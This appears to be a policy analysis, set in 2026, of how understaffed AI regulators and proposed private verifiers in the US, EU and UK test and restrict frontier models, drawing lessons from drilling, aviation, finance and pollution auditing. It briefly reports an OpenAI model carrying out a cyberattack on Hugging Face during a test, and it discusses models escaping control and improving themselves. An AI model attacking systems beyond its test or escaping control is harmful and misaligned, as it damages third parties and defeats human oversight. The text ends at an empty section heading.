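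According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the new classifier cannot be the whole reason the government relented, because its own testers also thought highly of the old safeguards, which officials had found inadequate on June 12. CAISI appears to have checked the safeguards independently, but officials had told it not to publish its evaluations, so people outside government have to rely on Anthropic for the results.

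### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, Cairncross's and Kratsios's, asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

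OpenAI agreed and began a limited release on June 26. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer", starting with 20 partners. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI described a looser process in which it supplied names and officials gave feedback. The company called the arrangement voluntary but did not want it to become the "long-term default".

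OpenAI said the model had not reached the highest level of cyber danger on the company's own scale. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model found possible starting points for an attack but did not produce a working attack. Accepting this assessment requires a good deal of trust because OpenAI defined the scale, ran the tests and reported the results, which is a reason for the government to run its own tests.

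CAISI then carried out further tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI approval, and the company announced a general release for July 9. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

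Transformer says CAISI was only peripherally involved in this case too. Both accounts could be true if CAISI ran the tests and others decided what to do with the results. CAISI's work may well have mattered more here than in the order against Anthropic, because OpenAI got its go-ahead only after the additional tests. But outsiders have not seen the results, so they cannot tell whether the review was a formality or could have produced a reason to hold the model back for longer.

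### Why critics called this licensing

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, described the government's approach as a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration who now often criticizes it, called the regime "informal", "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". OpenAI and Anthropic had to satisfy officials before they could sell freely, but unlike companies applying under an ordinary licensing law, they had no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal a refusal.

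The White House was right that OpenAI did not legally need permission for GPT-5.6, which could go ahead unless someone stopped it. But OpenAI had seen the Commerce Department force a rival's models off the market two weeks earlier, so it probably did not think it could safely refuse the request. It waited until officials were satisfied.

The legal basis for the order against Anthropic was weak in places. Lutnick relied on a power to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and on a rule meant to keep products from foreign military intelligence services. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called this use of export law unprecedented. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In guidance from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely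 was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's power to remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

MMS inspectors who lacked authority mostly gave way to the oil companies. Senior officials in Washington also lacked a law designed for the purpose, but they had enough power to stretch one written for something else. Officials who lack authority can therefore either defer to companies or improvise ways to block them, depending on how senior they are.

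The administration had serious reasons to act. Officials wanted to identify threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before companies released the models widely, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mayer Brown had doubts about the law but thought the concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis. A government that believed someone had found a way past the safeguards might reasonably act before investigating.

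Critics also warned that informal powers make it easy to favour some companies over others. That worry is plausible given the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which received a binding order while OpenAI received a request. But the difference may also have an innocent explanation, because Fable was already on sale and officials who thought it dangerous had to get it withdrawn, whereas OpenAI had not yet released its model and could hold it back.

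*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of rule by the White House "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rulemaking. The events of June support their point about stability, since the administration ruled out mandatory licensing on June 2, imposed a licence on June 12, and withdrew it on June 30.

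A shortage of staff explains little of this. Patent examiners who run out of time tend to approve applications because a refusal takes longer to justify. In June, however, the restrictive decision took less work. Stopping Anthropic's models took one letter that cited legal grounds but gave no details of the security concern, while restoring them took 18 days of meetings, testing and new safeguards.

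### CAISI after the summer

In July OpenAI disclosed that, during a test, one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that provides tools for sharing AI models. The framework in Trump's June order concerns access shortly before a model goes to outside partners, so even a perfect version of it could have come too late to prevent the attack.

The incident helped CAISI's supporters in Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had sponsored a bill to establish the office in law with $20 million a year, and the House science committee had approved it unanimously in June. He thought the office would eventually need closer to $100 million. Transformer reports that a House rule barred the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the lawmakers who control spending. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected $20 million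 to let CAISI do slightly more of what it already did.

By November, CAISI was weaker. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reported that Fall had resigned after a few months and that NIST's head was serving as acting director. Congress had been asking since August why CAISI no longer published its evaluations. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

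The renamed office still publishes some guidance. On October 16, NIST, through that office, joined the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in issuing ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes advice such as cutting agents off from most of the internet and expecting them to find any gap in the controls. The practices are voluntary, and a company's own leaders decide when it is safe to start or resume a test. The voluntary safety pact that Trump asked leading AI companies to adopt in September similarly depends on company leaders. He called for "tremendous self-policing", and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

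More money would ease CAISI's staff shortage, but its lack of authority matters more. Even with ten times as many testers, it would need each developer's consent, and officials could ignore or suppress its findings. CAISI itself has neither approved nor blocked any models, because it does not make those decisions. The government above it blocked one company's models, delayed another's, and allowed both within weeks.

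Some lawmakers want to address the authority problem by moving the office. The Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with testing products for danger, the same kind of problem MMS had. Members of the House science committee have discussed the Energy, State and War departments as alternatives. Those plans may change, because Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats intend to investigate AI companies and that one Democrat was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on frontier developers.

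### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers since August 2, 2026, and its AI Office does this work. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks to society at large, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

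The Commission can first demand documents and information, and fine a company that gives false or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, or it suspects a serious risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give them access. It can then require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, whereas MMS could fine an oil company at most $35,000 per violation per day.

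A developer of a very capable model must notify the European Commission, but does not need a licence or have to wait for a reply before releasing the model in Europe. If the AI Office is too busy to review it, the model stays on the market, as Madoff's business kept running while the SEC was occupied with other work.

Demanding information requires the fewest resources of these powers, since officials need only send a well-targeted letter. Its value depends on whether they follow up on the reply, which the SEC failed to do with Madoff.

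### Developers write the documents that officials read

Most leading developers in Europe and the United States have signed a code of practice, which the Commission accepts as a way to show that they comply with the law. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused.

Under the code's safety chapter, a developer writes its own framework for handling severe risks. It must cover four in particular: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. For each, the developer sets levels of risk, decides which level is acceptable, and explains what it will do as a model approaches that limit. It then applies the framework to each new model and sends the AI Office a report with the results and its reasons for thinking the model safe enough to release.

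Officials therefore start from the developer's own account of what counts as dangerous. Boeing similarly rated the hazard of an MCAS failure itself, and the FAA accepted the rating. Relying on developers this way is sensible as long as the AI Office can test some of their claims, because developers know their models best and officials have no established technical standard to impose instead. The AI Act gives the office the legal right to run such tests, but whether it can run them often enough depends on its staff.

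### About 35 supervisors

The AI Office has around 145 employees, according to a Commission official cited in *EU blir världens AI-polis*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. That total does not measure the office's supervisory staff, because the office also promotes the development and use of AI in Europe. Théophile Touzet, an AI researcher, estimates that about 35 employees oversee the most capable models and that this work will probably need more than 150.

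*EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech site AI Founders, reported in September that eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts had asked the Commission in an open letter for 160 staff by 2030. The article gives the current number as 36 and treats this as the entire EU enforcement team. This is so close to Touzet's number that both almost certainly refer to the same group. Both are unofficial estimates by people who want more supervision, but they agree with each other and are compatible with the Commission official's total.

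AI Founders expects a team of this size to act selectively, mostly in response to complaints. That is likely for the many smaller companies but less certain for the largest developers, because there are few of them. If ten companies made models in the top category, 35 people would be three or four for each, which is thin but far better than one MMS inspector for every 55 production facilities. Three or four people could read a developer's framework and reports carefully, but they could not also run their own tests on every major model, and an emergency at one company might take up everyone's time.

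Hiring is slow, largely because the EU's fixed pay scales prevent it from matching private salaries for AI specialists. The Federal Reserve research suggests that a small staff can achieve a lot by choosing carefully which firms to watch, but the AI Office must also choose which risks to prioritise. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, has warned it not to let headlines about Anthropic's models and the Hugging Face attack draw all its supervision towards cybersecurity and loss of control.

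Politics could also limit what the office does. The Trump administration has repeatedly objected when EU digital rules affect American companies, most recently over a fine on Google in July. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. If the Commission holds back for that reason, it will have ample legal authority but lack the political backing to use it, and outsiders may mistakenly blame the inaction on the office's small staff.

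For now, the AI Office's tightest constraint is a shortage of skilled staff. By December its enforcement powers were only four months old, too little time to tell whether it tends to allow or block models. In June a US export order, not an EU decision, kept Fable and Mythos from European users.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the resources that CAISI and the AI Office want, but less legal power than the AI Office. It has an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. Many took a pay cut to join. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, including CAISI's loan. The Associated Press, which excludes the loan, puts it at about eight times.

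| Body | People working on advanced models | Can it demand access? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Probably a few dozen | No | No |
| EU AI Office | About 35 of 145 | Yes | It can restrict or withdraw a model, but companies need no prior approval |
| AISI (UK) | More than 100 technical staff | No | No |

AISI seems to use its money well. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Fable and Mythos, listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISI. CAISI may also have found some, since developers choose what to include, but a testing body with more people would probably find more.

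The institute also has better connections within its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the national cybersecurity agency. Officials elsewhere in Whitehall are therefore more likely to hear about a problem than their American counterparts. But AISI lacks authority. Like CAISI, it relies on voluntary access and cannot make a developer fix anything, and it has neither approved nor blocked a model. It tested Fable's safeguards before the June launch, but Anthropic made the decision to release the model.

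## Private verifiers licensed to check AI developers

Government testers in the United States and Britain can examine a model only if its developer agrees, and the European Commission has strong powers but few people to use them. Some American lawmakers want to address these limits with independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government would license to assess how AI developers handle risk. The government could then supervise a few verifiers instead of hiring enough specialists to inspect every developer. The FAA had a similar reason for letting Boeing's employees check Boeing's aircraft, so these proposals need to avoid the failures of that arrangement.

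### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, is the most detailed of these plans. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer's duties depend on its revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Size | Outside check |
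|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained such a model | None, but it must publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

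Auditors and verifiers do different jobs. If a restaurant has a cleaning schedule, an auditor checks whether the staff follow it, while a verifier judges whether the schedule would keep the kitchen clean. Verifiers would also examine models that a developer uses only internally, which matters because an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face during a test.

A verifier must decide whether, with the developer's safeguards in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve help with weapons, a model escaping control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

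Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. If the chance is really 6 percent, the expected loss is $120 billion and the model fails. Verifiers have no established way to tell 1 percent from 6 percent, so a lenient verifier could pass almost any profitable model without saying anything provably false. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for assessments, and much would depend on how strict those requirements were.

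### Who licenses, chooses and pays the verifiers

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers. An applicant would submit a plan covering its testing methods, how it would keep them up to date, and its staff's qualifications. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Panels of outside experts could advise, but the office would still need people who can judge the quality of a test, and CAISI has few to spare.

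A very large developer picks its own licensed verifier. The bill lets large developers pay their yearly auditors as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but it has no matching rule on who pays verifiers. Since the developer hires the verifier, it would presumably also pay it, subject to any conflict-of-interest rules the Under Secretary writes. Verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the industry even though it supplied most of their income.

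The duty to hire a verifier starts a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, so if the rules take that long, the duty would start at least 18 months after the bill became law. If the office were too short-staffed to license anybody, the duty would never begin, and developers could keep releasing models without hiring a verifier. The bill lets the Under Secretary charge developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them.

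### What happens when a verifier objects

Verifiers would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If a verifier finds a weakness, it recommends a fix. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The Under Secretary receives the opinion, and the public gets a redacted version of the original report. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the verifier must send a further report within a week.

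A developer that denies the verifier access or ignores these deadlines faces fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. But the bill does not clearly require the developer to carry out the verifier's recommendations. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but it is unclear whether those rules would bind developers or only verifiers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verifier model and welcomed the bill, wants the government to have more power to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

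When a verifier believes catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days, immediately if necessary. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the secretary must show adequate evidence. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. A developer that disobeys can be fined up to $10 million a day.

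These rules would have changed the events of June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. An order under the bill must describe the danger "with reasonable particularity" and state what would end the suspension. The bill also bars all other officials, including the president, from restricting a model by any other route because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration might avoid this restriction by giving a different reason, as Lutnick did when he cited export law.

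### Losing a licence

The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was misleading, if it departs seriously from that plan, if it loses its independence, or if technology has made its methods obsolete. A verifier also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

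This gives verifiers a good reason to put doubts in writing. It might also encourage them to protect themselves with long lists of recommendations, where readers could miss a serious warning. Revocation would be the main threat they faced, because the bill protects them from lawsuits over disasters unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

The threat of losing a licence works best if there are many verifiers. If only two had the skills to assess the largest developers, revoking one licence would leave some developers unchecked or force the remaining verifier to take on everyone. Officials would probably hesitate to do it because they would depend on both verifiers, much as the FAA depended on Boeing's staff. The bill's sponsors seem to have anticipated this, since the bill would require congressional auditors to report every year on how many verifiers exist and how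 independent they are.

### The bill's status

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead Republican sponsor, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December.

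The Democrats' election victories then changed the negotiations. By December 1, Lori Trahan, the lead Democratic sponsor, was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced.

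### What the states require

The version introduced in July would displace most state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Of the state laws, California's SB 53 relies most on developers' own accounts. It requires them to publish safety policies, disclose risk analyses and report incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, published shortly before the bill became law. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it made leading developers' voluntary practices a legal duty, so none of them could quietly drop those practices.

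*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this design as a way to collect evidence while the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. It also recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating developers' claims. That advice is sensible, because a published policy is of little use if nobody outside the company can tell whether it works.

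Illinois's SB 315 will require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. IAPP called this the law's main difference from those of California and New York, and noted that the June draft of the federal bill would expand the idea considerably.

Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, dealt with the auditors themselves. SB 813 originally proposed that the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer could have used it as a defence in injury lawsuits. This would have given developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. A register is cheap to run and would help the state identify bad auditors, but it would not show that the others were competent.

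### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require independent evaluators to assess frontier developers. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

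Evaluators would not need a licence, however. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explained that they could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". His prediction is persuasive because a developer gains little from hiring a strict evaluator when its rivals can hire lenient ones.

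To suspend a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a suspension might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running. Because the draft would also stop states from suspending models, he thought it would probably make dangerous models harder to block than under existing law.

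Hashim thought the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security, escaped models and automated AI research. Bullock liked its rules on evaluators' access to information and saw some logic in the limits on government, according to *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a blog post that collected reactions. If you expect an administration to abuse an emergency power against a company it dislikes, you might reasonably want a judge to approve its use. The government had used such a power against Anthropic four months earlier. But this concern doesn't explain why evaluators should go unlicensed, since an independent panel could have kept licensing decisions away from politicians too.

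Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. Anthropic would revise the section on state law to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He defended the role of the courts but accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law, and he thought it was probably time to reconsider them. He also said Anthropic was still working on how to prevent "evaluator shopping", which means choosing the evaluator likely to be most lenient.

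The blogger who reproduced the statement objected that the Hugging Face attack would have fallen below the thresholds, and that the evaluator a developer picks may be the government's only source of information about what happens inside the company. If that evaluator misses a danger or plays it down, the Commerce Department will have little evidence to show a judge.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

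Critics of both bills fear that auditors will please whoever pays them, and economists have tested whether this happens in an experiment. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many factories to have a yearly environmental audit by a private firm. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state pollution board.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board for two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules and left the rest under the old system. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in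 the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59 percent did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

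The factories responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the most serious penalties. The board achieved this modest improvement without new pollution limits.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. It does show that the Anthropic draft's safeguard, a fee that doesn't depend on the result, is probably too weak, because an auditor still has a reason to report favorable results if it will otherwise lose next year's contract.

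Applying the Gujarat rules to AI would be harder. An engineer can check an auditor's reading by putting a probe in the same chimney, but two competent verifiers might honestly disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. A second verifier could still repeat parts of an assessment, such as testing whether a safety filter blocks a known attack. Random assignment also works better with hundreds of factories and many auditors than with five developers and three verifiers. Frequent reassignment would remove people who had just learned how a company works, but a verifier could stay for several years as long as the developer could not choose or dismiss it.

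### A self-regulatory body like FINRA

Another proposal would replace competing verifiers with a single industry-funded body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American brokerage firms. Nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public must join FINRA and pay its fees. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and approves its rules. Under the AI version, developers would have to be members to release frontier models, and the body would answer to a government agency.

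There would be only one inspection body, so developers could not shop around for a lenient inspector. The body could also pay more than the civil service, whose pay is a problem for both CAISI and the EU's AI Office. Members' fees would fund it, so it would not depend on Congress for its annual budget. Its inspectors would visit every major developer and learn to recognize unusually weak safeguards, which a verifier with one client could easily miss.

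But the industry would have far more influence over this body than brokers have over FINRA. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, few of which could threaten its budget. If five developers paid for the AI body, it would find it hard to act against any of them. The developers would also supply most of the people qualified to write its rules, an arrangement that worked badly when the American Petroleum Institute helped set offshore safety standards. A single body would also tend to miss the same kinds of problems at every developer.

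FINRA's history is mixed. Its predecessor, the NASD, held data that could have exposed Madoff and regularly examined his brokerage firm without finding the fraud, though it had no authority over investment advisers. In 2024 a federal appeals court decided that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body might therefore have to wait for a government agency to review its most serious penalty before imposing it, and that agency would need enough expertise to do so.

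### Comparison with Boeing's authorized representatives

Both bills move the checkers out of the company they check, which Boeing's arrangement did not.

| | Boeing's representatives | FRONTIER Act verifiers | Evaluators in Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Boeing | A separate organization | A separate organization |
| Who chooses them | Boeing, using FAA criteria | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer, from those who register |
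| Who pays | Boeing | Not specified, presumably the developer | The developer, but not by result |
| Access | Worked inside the company | Unredacted records, staff and systems on request | Also has access rights, which Bullock considers better |
| Duty to tell the government | No clear duty or route for some of the most important concerns about MCAS | All reports go to the government; imminent danger within 72 hours | Imminent danger within 72 hours |
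| Government re-check | FAA engineers could review the work themselves | The Under Secretary can order a repeat assessment | No power to set standards for evaluators |

The FRONTIER Act's biggest improvement is the duty to report. Four Boeing representatives knew about the test pilot's slow response to MCAS in the simulator, and apparently none of them told the FAA. A verifier that learned something similar about an AI model would have to include it in a report sent to the government and the developer at the same time. If it knowingly left the information out, it would break the law and could lose its licence. Verifiers would also face less of the pressure that many of Boeing's representatives described, because the developer would not control their promotions or be able to sack them individually.

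Verifiers outside the company can miss problems that insiders would hear about, however. Boeing's representatives learned about problems because they worked alongside the engineers who found them. A verifier gets records on request, so it has to know what to ask for. An outsider reviewing the 737 MAX might never have heard of the simulator session, and might have accepted the description of MCAS as a minor addition to an existing system. Verifiers who work in the developer's offices all year would hear more than those who visit twice a year.

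Both bills leave the developer free to choose its verifier. Boeing chose individuals and a developer would choose an organization, but in both cases a checker that causes too much trouble may not be hired again. Congress could fix this fairly cheaply by having the Under Secretary assign licensed verifiers and pay them from a fund to which all very large developers contribute. The FRONTIER Act's conflict-of-interest rules might partly solve the problem, but the current text requires the developer to hire the verifier itself, so random assignment would probably need an amendment.

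Re-checking depends on the government's own expertise. The FAA had engineers and test pilots who could examine a Boeing design, even if they did not examine MCAS closely enough. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, but mainly from another licensed verifier, which might use the same methods and want the same clients. In Gujarat the engineers repeated measurements routinely and at random, so auditors knew they might check any reading. An official who orders a repeat only after becoming suspicious will miss the verifiers whose reports look fine. Random re-checks of even a small share of the work would help more, if the government had a few testers who could do them.

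## Would a thinly staffed AI licensing body approve or block?

The United States has no AI licensing body, meaning an agency whose permission developers need before training, using or releasing a model. The best evidence about how a small one would behave comes from regulators of other industries.

| Case | Main shortage | If the regulator did nothing | Deadline | Who supplied the evidence | Who got the blame | Outcome |
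|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling permits before 2010 | Expertise, then hours | No drilling | 30 days for exploration plans | BP | BP and the agency, after the blowout | Quick approval |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Hours and expertise | No flying | Boeing's own schedule | Boeing | Boeing and the FAA, after two crashes | Approval |
| Madoff | Expertise | Business continued | No decision due | Mostly Madoff | The SEC, after he confessed | Inquiries closed |
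| Patents | Hours | No patent | Fixed hours per application | Applicant and examiner | Rarely anyone | More approvals as hours fell |
| Thrifts supervised from Dallas | Hours and expertise | Business continued | No decision due | Thrifts, checked by examiners | Unclear; the insurance fund paid | More risk and more failures |
| New chemicals since 2016 | Hours and expertise | No production | 90 days, often suspended | Manufacturer | EPA, for delay | Delay and conditions |
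| Existing chemicals | Hours | Sales continued | One year to propose a rule, mostly missed | EPA's own evaluations | Rarely anyone, because harm is hard to trace | Chemicals stayed on sale |
| New medicines | Hours, until fees paid for staff | No sales | 10 to 12 months | Drug company | The FDA, if patients were harmed | Delay, then hurried approvals near the deadline |

The default rule explains only part of this table. With Madoff, the thrifts and both groups of chemicals, a short-staffed regulator let whatever the law prescribed continue. The rule doesn't explain drilling, the 737 MAX or patents, where nothing could go ahead without an official's approval and officials gave it anyway.

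A default of no seems to cause delay only when reviewers can see a reason for doubt and can leave it unresolved with little consequence for themselves. EPA's chemical reviewers could do both. The official who approved the deep cement plug at Macondo knew too little about lockdown sleeves to doubt what BP told him. Patent examiners may well have doubts, but they have to write them up as a legal argument within a fixed number of hours.

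Fear of blame can make regulators more cautious too, though less reliably. The New Orleans drilling office slowed down after the blowout, even though its staff was much the same. But FAA officials knew that a crash would be traced to the aircraft, and they still missed the danger. EPA's sharp swings in how many chemicals it restricted suggest that politics can override all these factors.

### What the bills do when a reviewer runs late

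Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model, and information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before release and again after any substantial modification. Reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They would have 30 days to complete the review, with a single 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

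The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported that the developer could deploy it anyway if the government did not finish on time. Deployment would therefore be blocked by default for up to 60 days, then allowed. An overworked NSA team would approve models by missing its deadlines, without any official signing off. A developer might even benefit from answering questions slowly, unless the regulations let reviewers pause the deadline.

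OpenAI had suggested a similar rule in June, in a blueprint for federal law. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them, and developers could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan (2026) objected in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that such a system "binds least when capacity is thinnest". Her criticism applies equally to the deadline in Gottheimer's bill, although his reviewers would have more power until the deadline.

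On November 30, Dario Amodei published a broader plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which rejects a pause in AI development and proposes five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a pace of progress tied to safety. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use through a defined administrative process.

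The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their own successors. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model for that work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait.

A waiting period needs very few staff because it delays every model, whether or not anyone is reviewing it. But it also ends automatically. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. A busy agency would have to find time to make the case for an extension, or the model could start work on its successor after three months at most.

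Summaries of Amodei's plan by Hot Air, Common Dreams (2026) and the Greek technology site Infocom mention no deadline for the tests and no rule for a tester who runs late. A shortage of testers would delay models if developers must wait for the results, but would let models through if they may go ahead unless the government blocks them. Congress would have to choose between these rules, and Anthropic's lobbying gives little reason to expect the company to press for the stricter one. Charlie Bullock, who liked much of Amodei's essay, pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted was its October draft, which would require the government to persuade a judge before it could stop a model.

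Other lawmakers were considering similar powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators also wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies.

### The case for rubber-stamping

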